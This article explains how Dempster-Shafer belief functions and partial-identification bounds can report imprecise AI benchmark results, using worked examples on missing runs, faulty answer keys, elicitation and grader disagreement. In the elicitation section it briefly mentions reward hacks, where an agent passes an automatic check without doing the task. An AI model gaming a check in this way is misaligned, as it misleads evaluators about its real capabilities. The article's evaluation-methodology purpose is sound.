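# Reporting Imprecise AI Capability Evaluations with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions

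## What a single benchmark score leaves out, and what a belief function is

AI capability evaluations measure what a model can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed list of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt passes. The result is usually a benchmark score, the share of those tasks that the model passes. Dempster-Shafer theory, also known as evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for uncertainty that grew out of work by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer in the 1960s and 1970s. It extends ordinary probability by letting an evaluator assign weight to a whole set of possible answers without dividing it among them. The evaluator can then compute a lower and an upper probability for a claim, which is useful when some of the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because some tasks crashed or graders disagree.

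In an invented example, a model attempts 200 tasks, passing 118 and failing 62. The other 20 are unresolved items, tasks whose result is missing, disputed or too coarse to count as a pass or a fail. Counting them as fails gives a score of 118 out of 200, or 59%, while dropping them gives 118 out of 180, or 65.6%. A later manual review finds 6 passes among the 20, which makes the score 124 out of 200, or 62%.

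The 6.6-point gap between 59% and 65.6% comes entirely from how the unresolved items are scored. Counting them as fails assumes that none would have passed, while dropping them amounts to assuming that they would have passed at the same rate as the rest, or about 13 of the 20. The review found 6 passes, and neither rule uses any information that could have predicted that number.

### What evaluators do with missing results

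Published evaluations differ in how they treat runs that end without a valid score. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of AI agents doing medical tasks, gave a 0 to all 240 such runs (2.2%). That choice is easy to defend here because 234 of them had no valid answer submitted, which is plausibly the agent's fault, and the 240 runs fell almost evenly across the study's four conditions. *Group of Skills* (2026), which tests ways for agents to look up stored instructions, drops any run spoiled by an outage, a crashed environment or a logging failure, but counts timeouts as fails.

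A third option is to run the task again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up programs, fills each gap with a continuation or a fresh run, so no result is missing or scored as zero for an infrastructure reason. For its eight agents with three runs per task, it reports 768 scored runs, along with 215 that ended on failed calls to the model provider and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. Reruns are probably the best repair where the budget allows them, but they can still bias the results slightly. If long attempts crash more often than short ones and also pass at a different rate, the completed runs won't accurately reflect how the model does on that task.

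The missing share can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of the trials, before breaking down how agents fail. The same analysis graded timed-out attempts on the state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed, so counting every timeout as a failure would have misgraded those attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified when evaluating its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems.

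A recorded result may also be wrong. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists answer keys with errors, which penalise correct answers, and tasks whose reference solution fails the grader. When no attempt passes a task, the paper recommends suspecting the task or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable.

A figure such as 59% shows none of this. An evaluator can explain the unresolved items in a note, and many do, but the reader then has to work out how those items affect the score. Replacing the score with a probability distribution over scores only partly helps. Denœux (2026) warns in *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets* that, with small samples or poor data, a single distribution can also give "a false impression of precision".

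### Mass, belief and plausibility

A belief function starts from a question with exactly one true answer. The list of possible answers is the frame. For the question "what is the model's benchmark score?", the frame in the invented case has 21 members, from 59% (none of the 20 unresolved items passes) to 69% (all of them do). A coarser frame with three members is enough for working by hand:

- low: a score below 60%;
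- middle: a score from 60% up to, but not including, 65%;
- high: a score of 65% or more.

A mass function, written m, gives each set of answers a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, and the masses of all the sets add up to 1. Mass on a set is weight on the statement that the truth lies somewhere in that set, and on nothing more specific. A set with positive mass is called a focal set. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, stresses that a mass of 0.9 on a pair of answers differs from 0.45 on each of them, and most of what is new in the theory follows from that difference. The number of non-empty sets that could carry mass grows from seven for a frame of three answers to more than two million for the frame of 21 scores, but in practice a few focal sets are usually enough.

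To see where masses might come from, suppose that before the hand review, a script re-reads the logs of the 20 unresolved items and reports 6 passes. Audits of the script on earlier benchmarks have shown what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often.

| State of the script | Probability | What a report of 6 passes then implies | Focal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.5 | 6 passes, a score of 62% | {middle} |
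| It swaps passes and fails | 0.1 | 14 passes, a score of 66% | {high} |
| It may overlook passes but invents none | 0.2 | 6 passes or more, a score of 62% to 69% | {middle, high} |
| Its output is unrelated to the logs | 0.2 | Nothing new | {low, middle, high} |

The probability of each state becomes the mass of the set in the last column. A claim about the score is also a set of answers: "the score is at least 60%" is the set {middle, high}. For any claim A, the two bounds are

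Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B inside A,

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A.

Bel(A) is the belief in a claim A, or its lower probability. Pl(A) is the plausibility of A, or its upper probability. The belief interval [Bel(A), Pl(A)] bounds the probability that A is true and is not a range of scores.

For "at least 60%", three focal sets lie wholly inside the claim: {middle} with 0.5, {high} with 0.1 and {middle, high} with 0.2, so its belief is 0.8. All four focal sets overlap the claim, so its plausibility is 1. For "the score is high", only {high} lies inside, which gives a belief of 0.1. The sets {high}, {middle, high} and {low, middle, high} overlap it, which gives a plausibility of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. The belief and plausibility of every claim on this frame, calculated the same way, are as follows.

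| Claim | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {low} | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {middle} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {high} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| {low, middle} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {low, high} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| {middle, high} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| {low, middle, high} | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The plausibility of a claim always equals 1 minus the belief in its denial, so either column can be calculated from the other. For example, the denial of "high" is {low, middle}, which has belief 0.5, so the plausibility of "high" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The masses can also be calculated from the beliefs. Subtracting the beliefs in {middle} and {high} from the belief in {middle, high} gives 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2, the mass on the pair. Unlike the probabilities of two mutually exclusive answers, the beliefs in "middle" and "high" don't add up to the belief in "one or the other". They add up to 0.6, while the belief in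 the pair is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is support for "middle or high" that favours neither.

### Probabilities and plain sets as special cases

If every focal set holds a single answer, any focal set that overlaps a claim also lies inside it. Belief and plausibility are then equal, and both are an ordinary probability. For example, a script that could only work (0.8) or swap the labels (0.2) would put 0.8 on {middle} and 0.2 on {high}, and every claim would have a single probability.

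At the other extreme, all the mass is on one set. A claim then has belief 1 if it contains the whole set, plausibility 0 if it contains none of it, and the interval [0, 1] if it contains only part of it. With no script and no review, the 20 unresolved items put all the mass on the set of scores from 59% to 69%. The claim "at least 55%" gets [1, 1], "at least 70%" gets [0, 0], and "at least 60%" gets [0, 1]. Most belief functions fall between these extremes. For example, *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) builds belief functions with nested or partitioned focal sets from election polls.

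### Total ignorance and a fair coin

Two evaluators assess whether a model's next attempt at a task will pass. The first knows nothing about the model or the task, so they put all the mass on {pass, fail}, and the claim "it will pass" gets the interval [0, 1]. The second has watched enough attempts at the task to be certain that the pass rate is one half, so they put 0.5 on {pass} and 0.5 on {fail}, and the claim gets the interval [0.5, 0.5].

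Someone who insists on a single number will probably say 0.5 in both situations. The old justification for doing so under ignorance is Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Denœux objects that the answer then depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Splitting "fail" into "wrong answer" and "timeout" lowers the probability of a pass from one half to one third, although nobody has learned anything about the model. Putting all the mass on the whole frame avoids this problem, because the interval for "pass" is [0, 1] both before and after the split.

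Many Bayesian statisticians were not persuaded. They hold that a rational person's uncertainty should always take the form of one probability distribution. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls John Pratt writing in 1986 that decisions that don't conform to subjective expected utility are incoherent. Shafer's position was milder than his critics assumed. He didn't regard either the Bayesian calculus or his own as a norm of rationality, and thought that each might or might not give a persuasive result on a given problem. The critics do have a practical point, because reporting an interval of [0, 1] is honest but doesn't help someone who has to make a decision.

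### Where the idea came from, and what the numbers mean

The script follows a construction that Dempster (1967) set out for statistical inference in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. The construction uses two spaces, with known probabilities on the first and a mapping that sends each of its points to a set of points in the second. In the example, the known probabilities belong to the states of the script, and the mapping sends each state to the score bands that the report does not rule out in that state. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, describes the mass of a set on this construction as the probability of knowing only that the answer lies in it. Belief in a claim is then the probability that the script is in a state that establishes the claim, and plausibility is the probability that it is in a state that does not rule the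 claim out. The score is a fixed fact about 200 finished attempts, and only the state of the script is random.

The construction also assumes that the report does not change the probabilities of the states. Shafer describes this as continuing to believe them after the message has arrived, an idea that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. The assumption fails if, for example, the script nearly always reports 0 or 20 passes when its output is unrelated to the logs. A report of 6 is then evidence that the output is related to the logs, so the 0.2 on the whole frame is too high. Keeping the audited probabilities is reasonable only when the evaluator has no such knowledge of how the script behaves.

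Shafer studied Dempster's articles in 1971 and kept the arithmetic but changed its interpretation. His dissertation renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and reserved the word probability for objective chances. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, made the theory widely known. In his interpretation, a mass measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a set of answers. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw a man, but this witness is drunk 20% of the time. The testimony therefore gives a mass of 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the set of all three suspects. The 0.8 means that the testimony is as strong as a message with an 80% chance of meaning what it says, not that the murderer was picked by chance. An evaluator could weigh a reviewer's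 complaint about a faulty answer key in the same way, but the mass would then be a judgement not backed by an audit.

The bounds can also be read as limits on a set of ordinary probabilities. Dividing each mass among the members of its focal set, in any proportions, gives a probability distribution that stays within every belief and plausibility bound in the table. In the example, the 0.2 on {middle, high} can be split in any way between those two answers, and the 0.2 on the whole frame can go anywhere. Giving both masses to "high" yields its upper bound of 0.5, and giving it neither yields its lower bound of 0.1. The upper bounds for "middle" (0.9) and "high" (0.5) cannot both hold at once, because each requires all of the same 0.4. The set of all such distributions is called the set of compatible probabilities, or credal set. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*,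 notes that the belief in each claim is the lowest probability that any member of the set gives it.

Every belief function has a set of compatible probabilities, but some sets of probabilities have lower bounds that no belief function can reproduce. Denœux gives the example of two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The lowest possible probability of two heads is 0, and the lowest possible probability of at least one head is 1/2, which occurs when the tosses always agree. A belief function that matched the values for each toss and for two heads would need a belief of at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1 in at least one head, so it could not match the lower bound of 1/2.

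The interval [0.1, 0.5] for "the score is high" means something different on each reading. For Dempster, the script has a 10% chance of being in a state that establishes the claim and a 50% chance of being in one that establishes it or leaves it open. For Shafer, the evidence supports the claim to degree 0.1 and its denial to degree 0.5, and there need not be a true probability in the interval. On the compatible-set reading, there is a true probability, and the evaluator knows only its limits. Shafer regards bounds on a set of probabilities as a different theory from his own, and Denœux likewise calls the set of compatible probabilities a purely formal device. The arithmetic in the tables is the same on every reading, and problems arise mainly when someone switches between readings while combining several belief functions.

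## Stating the claim and sorting the defects in the evidence

Before assigning any mass, an evaluator has to settle what the question is. "How well does the model do on these tasks?" could refer to any of three quantities:

- the benchmark score, obtained with the prompts, tools and limits that the evaluator used;
- the success rate, which is the model's probability of passing a new task from the population that the benchmark samples, with the same set-up;
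- the attainable score, which is the highest score the model could reach on this benchmark with better prompts, tools or compute, within a stated budget.

In the invented example, the hand review left the model with 124 passes in 200 tasks. That result supports different statements about each quantity.

| Quantity | "It is at least 60%" | "It is below 70%" |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | True, since 124 of 200 is 62% | True |
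| Success rate | Weakly supported: a model with a rate just under 60% would pass 124 or more about 3 times in 10 | Well supported: a model with a rate of 70% would pass 124 or fewer about 1 time in 100 |
| Attainable score | True, leaving aside luck in the run | Unsupported: nobody has tried the better set-ups |

The benchmark score is known exactly once the review is over. The success rate is still uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, because another 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different count. Both entries for the success rate assume that the tasks are a random sample of some population.

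A claim about the success rate therefore has to name the population. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an operational profile, a term from software engineering for a probability distribution over the inputs that users will send. It defines reliability as the probability that the model completes a set number of future tasks drawn from that profile without a failure, which can be a much stricter standard than the success rate. A model with a 62% success rate completes five independent tasks in a row only about 9% of the time.

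Naming the population of tasks is hard. After enlarging its task set, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, wrote that the work had highlighted the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wants to measure. The choice can reverse a conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

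Once the quantity is fixed, the evaluator can ask how each defect affects the evidence about it. Some defects make a result set-valued, meaning the evaluator knows only that it is one of several possibilities. Others add randomness, so repeating the evaluation would give a different number. A defect can also make the evidence measure a slightly different quantity from the one in the claim. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces only the randomness.

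### Wrong keys, missing runs and coarse grades

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a recent physics benchmark, has most of these defects on a small scale. It consists of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Five agents each attempted every problem once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web search and 46 without.

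Astra's first count was lower than 49 because Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they learned that the reference solutions to those problems contained subtle errors, and Astra's answer was correct according to the repaired solution in every case. A model this strong can easily make fewer mistakes than the answer key contains. On a benchmark of 50 problems, each error in the key that marks a correct answer wrong lowers the score by 2 percentage points, so three of them would have turned 98% into 92% and quadrupled the apparent failure rate.

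A result that depends on a doubtful answer key is the set {pass, fail} until someone checks the key, and then it becomes an ordinary pass or fail. But a check that starts from the answers a strong model missed can find only wrongly failed answers, not wrongly passed ones. The risk of a wrong pass is probably small in TheoPhysEval, because the key and the agent's answer would have to contain the same wrong number. It isn't zero, since some of the experts used AI tools on their own problems and might have picked up an error that the tested agents share.

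A question can also have more than one defensible answer. Two of the 50 prompts did not fully specify their conventions, so the team accepted the conventions the agents had chosen. More grading would not have resolved the ambiguity. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) explains why for labels from language models. Suppose an instruction asks for comments to be labelled toxic or safe and doesn't mention sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic on one reading of the instruction and safe on another. If the labels don't depend on which reading the instruction's author intended, collecting more of them reveals nothing further about that intention.

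Anahtarci shows that if a share D of the cases has two or more admissible labels, any method that learns from such labels has a worst-case error rate of at least D/2. If 10% of cases are ambiguous, the worst-case error rate is therefore at least 5%, regardless of the number of labels. Rewording the instruction may help. In a test on a small Qwen model, one wording produced a certified error floor above zero and a paraphrase did not, but the certificate applies only to how that model reads the instruction, not to how people read it.

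Whether a run counts as missing depends on the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems with web search and 46 without it. One of its four misses with web search came from repeatedly hitting the limit on output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. It solved the same problem without web search. If the claim is about the agent as configured, the limit is part of the set-up and the result is a fail. If the claim is about the same agent with a higher limit, the result is {pass, fail}. The evaluator has to make the same decision about the 8-hour cutoff that the team set for most problems, preferably before anyone sees the results. A crash unrelated to the agent leaves the result open under either claim.

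Grades can be too coarse for a claim about passes even when every run finishes. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending theoretical physics research, gives each task a grade such as 4/5. In one 29-task part of the benchmark, the model GLM-5.2 has full marks on 9 tasks, at least half marks on another 10, less than half on 5, and "NA" on 5. It therefore passes 9 tasks if a pass requires full marks and 19 if half marks are enough, with 5 results missing either way. Stating the pass mark in the claim removes the difference of 10, but only reruns or bounds can deal with the missing results.

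### Variation between runs and too few tasks

Agents often give different answers when they repeat a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

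This split affects how best to spend an evaluation budget. Suppose a third of the 200 tasks in the invented example behave like coin tosses, and the model always passes or always fails the rest. Repeating the whole benchmark would then typically move the score by about 2 points. The standard error of the success rate is 3.4 points with one run per task. Six runs per task, the number METR uses, would lower it only to 2.9 points, because the 200 tasks would be the same. The same number of runs spread over 1,200 different tasks would lower it to 1.4 points. Repeated runs are still useful when the claim concerns these particular tasks, or when new tasks are expensive to write.

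Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once per problem and warn readers about the resulting error. They consider the differences between results with and without web search, including Astra's 49 against 46, to be well within that error.

The number of tasks can also overstate how much evidence there is. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it. Most of the gap came from a linked group of problems in electronic structure theory. With web search, the agent made a sign error early in its analysis and carried it through the group. Linked failures like these are closer to one observation than to several, and a standard error calculated as if they were independent will be too small.

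### When the benchmark is too easy at the top

A benchmark can measure weak models well but strong ones poorly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, examined 158 benchmarks using the published scores of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. One of their measures is the room left above the average score, with more capable models weighted more heavily. This was 62 points for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, 11 for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and 8 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They note that the leading models now score so close together on many benchmarks that small gaps are often noise.

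A near-perfect score is a valid benchmark score and good evidence about the success rate on similar tasks. But the result is set-valued when used to judge performance on harder tasks, because the model's ability could be anywhere at or above the level of the hardest tasks it reliably passes.

METR's time horizons are an example. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it.

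METR (2026) reports, in a note on modelling assumptions from the same month, that it used about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task and comes from extending the fitted curve past the data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the chart, attributes the interval's width to the shortage of long tasks, since tasks that a model passes about half the time provide most of the information about its horizon. METR added a warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. On this evidence, it is reasonable to claim that Opus 4.6's horizon is at least 5 hours but not that it is at most 66 hours, although both bounds come from the same interval.

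The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. It covers randomness from the choice of tasks, which METR says often changes the estimate by a factor of 2 in either direction. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and a reduction of that size would take a 12-hour estimate down to 7.8 hours. If the evaluator can't tell which curve is right, the honest result is the set of estimates from the defensible curves.

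Errors in the human times can shift the scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that ordinary uncertainty in these times widens the intervals by 14%, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

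The obvious fix is to add harder tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this raise the ceiling, but grading them depends on human judgement, so an evaluator who adopts them will probably have fewer problems at the top of the scale but more disputed grades.

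### Why weak elicitation bounds capability from one side only

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. It includes choosing the prompts, tools and scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) and allowing enough compute. METR does this on a small, separate set of tasks before its main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens.

Changing one setting can change how much work a model does. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for agents doing end-to-end physics research, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $10.35 at its maximum effort setting and $2.79 one setting lower. GPT-6 Astra averaged 194 tool calls at maximum effort and 78 one setting lower. These figures measure effort rather than success, but they show why a claim about what a model "can do" is incomplete unless it states the budget.

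Chandra and colleagues ran their agents in ordinary consumer software. They suggest that specialised scaffolds or different pairings of model and software might do better, and they expect that human feedback would substantially improve the weaker agents. Their results show a small elicitation gap. Opus solved 46 problems in each condition, but it solved the problem with the token limit only without web search, so it solved at least 47 different problems across the two. The attainable score is therefore at least 94%, compared with a benchmark score of 92% in each condition.

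In the invented example, the model scored s = 62% with one set-up. Its attainable score, s*, is the highest score over all permitted set-ups, including the one already tried, so s* ≥ s. The scores therefore justify putting all the mass on the set of values from 62% to 100%. The claim "the attainable score is at least 60%" gets the belief interval [1, 1], and "the attainable score is below 70%" gets [0, 1].

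Analysing the same scores differently can't justify raising the belief in "below 70%". Imagine two models that pass the same 124 tasks with the evaluator's set-up. Better tools wouldn't improve the first model's score, but would raise the second's to 90%. Any rule that calculates masses from the scores alone must give both models the same masses, so if it gives positive belief to "below 70%" for the first model, it also does so for the second. More tasks or more runs with the same set-up don't help, because the two models could still get the same scores.

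The lower bound also needs care, because a lucky run can overstate the model's average performance with that set-up, and a pass counts only if the model did the task. METR looks for reward hacks, in which an agent passes the automatic check without doing the task, and rescores those runs after human review.

An upper bound has to come from other evidence. Suppose later work on ten earlier models raised seven of their scores by at most 10 points and the other three by more. An evaluator who thinks the new model resembles them could put a mass of 0.7 on scores from 62% to 72% and 0.3 on scores from 62% to 100%. The claim "the attainable score is below 75%" then has belief 0.7 and plausibility 1. The 0.7 depends on two assumptions: that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and that the later work came close to the best those models could do. Someone who doubts either assumption should move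 mass to the wider range.

The table lists the treatment for each defect.

| Defect | Effect on the evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing runs | Set-valued, unless the claim includes the limit that stopped the run, which makes it a fail | Rerun where possible and carry the rest as {pass, fail} |
| Disputed or wrong answer keys | Set-valued until someone settles the answer | Have experts check the key, including for a sample of passes, and carry what remains as {pass, fail} |
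| Coarse grades | Set-valued if the grade doesn't determine a pass or a fail | State the pass mark in the claim, and carry grades that still fit both outcomes as {pass, fail} |
| Variation between runs | Randomness | Run each task several times and average |
| Too few tasks | Randomness, which is larger when tasks fail together | Add tasks, treat linked tasks as a group, and add sampling error to the bounds |
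| Benchmark too easy at the top | Set-valued for claims about harder tasks | Add harder tasks, or report only "at least this level" |
| Weak elicitation | Shifts the quantity from the attainable score to the score with one set-up | State the set-up and budget, claim only a lower bound, and take any upper bound from separate evidence |

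## Turning missing and disputed results into bounds

Before the hand review, the model in the invented example has 118 passes, 62 fails and 20 unresolved tasks. An evaluator can record this by giving each task the set of results that the evidence still allows: {pass}, {fail} or {pass, fail}.

We can assign masses to these sets by considering whether the model passed a task picked at random from the 200. Each task has a 1/200 chance of being picked, so it adds 1/200 to the mass of its set. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) treats imprecise experimental results in the same way.

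| Focal set | Tasks | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| {pass} | 118 | 0.59 |
| {fail} | 62 | 0.31 |
| {pass, fail} | 20 | 0.10 |

The belief that the chosen task is a pass is 118/200, or 59%. The plausibility is 138/200, or 69%, because the 20 unresolved tasks could also be passes. The probability of choosing a pass equals the benchmark score, so this belief interval is also the range of possible scores. But the 59% is a degree of belief about the chosen task, not about the score. The claim "the score is at least 60%" belongs to a different frame, the set of possible scores, and its belief interval is still [0, 1].

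Economists reached the same two numbers by another route. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of what incomplete data can establish, begins with a problem that Charles Manski posed in 1989. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know what share have a home six months later, but by then they can locate only some of them. Manski split the unknown share into a part that the data reveal and a part that they don't. For the benchmark, with r as the pass rate among the unresolved items, the split is

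score = (118/180) × (180/200) + r × (20/200) = 0.59 + 0.10r.

The data don't constrain r, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the score lies between 59% and 69%. Manski later developed these worst-case bounds further with Joel Horowitz.

The two methods agree in general, not just in this example. Whatever the true results of the unresolved items, the share of results in any set K must be at least the share of observations whose sets lie wholly inside K, which is Bel(K) by definition. The survey proves that these inequalities use all the information in the data. *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018) notes that mathematicians who study random sets call belief and plausibility the containment and hitting functionals.

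### What a single score assumes about r

Reporting a single score requires assuming a value for r, the pass rate among the unresolved items. Counting those items as fails sets r to 0, while dropping them sets it to the pass rate among the resolved tasks, 118/180, or 0.656. The 180 resolved tasks can't rule out either value, so the evaluator has to defend the choice by explaining how the results went missing.

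Setting r to 0 is right when whatever stopped the run is part of the task, as with the token limit discussed earlier. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of memory as the agent's failure, and *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark on tasks that run in the background, does the same when an agent exhausts its budget. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark on analysing spatial biology data, goes further and counts every crashed evaluation as a fail. Its documentation calls this conservative because it penalises models that crash. But because the resulting score may understate a model's ability, it is conservative only for deciding whether the model is good enough to use, not for deciding whether it is too weak to be dangerous.

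Dropping the items is reasonable when the cause was unrelated to the task and the model's behavior, such as a provider outage at an arbitrary moment. It is harder to defend when the rule for dropping them depends on the result. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), agents deal with a simulated user, and an audit found that 11% of that user's decisions were wrong. The study excludes a run for this reason only when the wrong decision could have changed a criterion that the run failed. Removing only failed runs can raise the pass rate but never lower it, and runs that passed because of a wrong decision stay in. Recording both kinds of run as {pass, fail} would avoid this bias.

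When only a small share of runs lack scores, the bounds are narrow and the choice of how to count those runs hardly matters. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, excludes unscored runs in one type of analysis and counts them as unsuccessful in another. Only 11 of the 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments have no score, so the two conventions can differ by at most about half a percentage point overall. The difference could be larger in a single condition if most of the 11 runs fell there.

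An evaluator can assume a range for r rather than fixing a single value or leaving r unrestricted. The survey recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. For the invented benchmark, the result might look like this.

| Assumption | Passes among the 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 20 | 59% to 69% |
| The model did no better on these 20 than on the other 180 | 0 to 13 | 59% to 65.5% |
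| Eight of the 20 hit a time limit that is part of the task | 0 to 12 | 59% to 65% |
| Eight hit the time limit, and the model did no better on the other 12 than on the 180 | 0 to 7 | 59% to 62.5% |

The review's 6 passes fall inside every range, but a plausible assumption can exclude the true score. Assuming that the model passed at least half of the unresolved items would have given a range of 64% to 69%, which excludes the actual score of 62%. Listing the assumptions separately lets a reader reject one and still use the rest of the table.

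### Partial credit and graders with known error rates

Where a benchmark gives partial credit, each item gets a range of possible credit instead of a set of pass/fail results. The lowest possible score is the average of the bottoms of these ranges, and the highest is the average of the tops. Suppose 8 of the 20 unresolved items each deserve between 0.25 and 0.75 of a pass, and the other 12 could each deserve anything from 0 to 1. The total lies between 118 + 2 = 120 and 118 + 6 + 12 = 136, so the score is between 60% and 68%.

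With more than two grades, the whole mass function is worth keeping because bounds on the share of results below each cut-off lose information. In an example from the survey, a third of the results are missing and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 3. A distribution can satisfy the bounds at every cut-off while putting only 1/9 of the results between 1 and 2. The mass function rules this distribution out because 2/9 of all results are known to lie between 1 and 2, so the belief in that interval is 2/9.

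Two graders' totals can also understate how much they disagree. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on protecting personal information, reports an accuracy of 71.5% for the model Qwen2.5-7B with one model as the grader and 74.4% with another. The graders must disagree on at least 2.9% of the answers, but they could disagree on far more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Worst-case bounds therefore have to be calculated from both graders' grades on each answer, not from the two accuracies.

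If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes mistakes, but not where, they can still bound the share of correct answers. Let w be the share of answers that the grader passes and θ the share that are really correct. Tests on answers with known status show that the grader passes at least a share a of the correct ones and fails at least a share b of the incorrect ones. The correct answers alone then produce passes amounting to at least aθ, so w ≥ aθ. The grader also can't pass more than all the correct answers plus a share 1 − b of the incorrect ones, so w ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ). Rearranging both gives

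(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. If the grader passes 60% of the answers, and a is 0.90 and b is 0.95, the true share is between 57.9% and 66.7%. If 0.90 and 0.95 were the exact rates instead of minimums, the true share would be a single number, 64.7%.

### What a panel of model graders can establish

Many evaluators ask several language models to grade the same answers and treat agreement as a sign that the grade is right. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) work out how much can be learned from such a panel when the models' errors may be related in any way. Older methods for estimating graders' error rates without an answer key usually assume that the errors are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption because language models share training data, benchmarks and methods.

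There is good reason to drop the assumption that models' errors are independent. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well 14 language models spot invalid outputs from other models. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, and all 14 caught the same 2%. If the models were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would have to miss about 91% of the invalid outputs for all 14 to miss the same 26%, and then there would be practically none that all 14 caught. Independent errors can't produce both figures even if the models' error rates differ.

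Without assuming independence or having outside information about accuracy, we can't use a panel's votes to narrow down the share of correct answers. The panel might produce each pattern of votes just as often for correct answers as for incorrect ones, and then any share from 0 to 1 would fit the votes. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many votes as incorrect ones doesn't help, because both could get equally many. Adding votes doesn't help either, since the same argument applies to a panel of any size and to repeated questions to one model.

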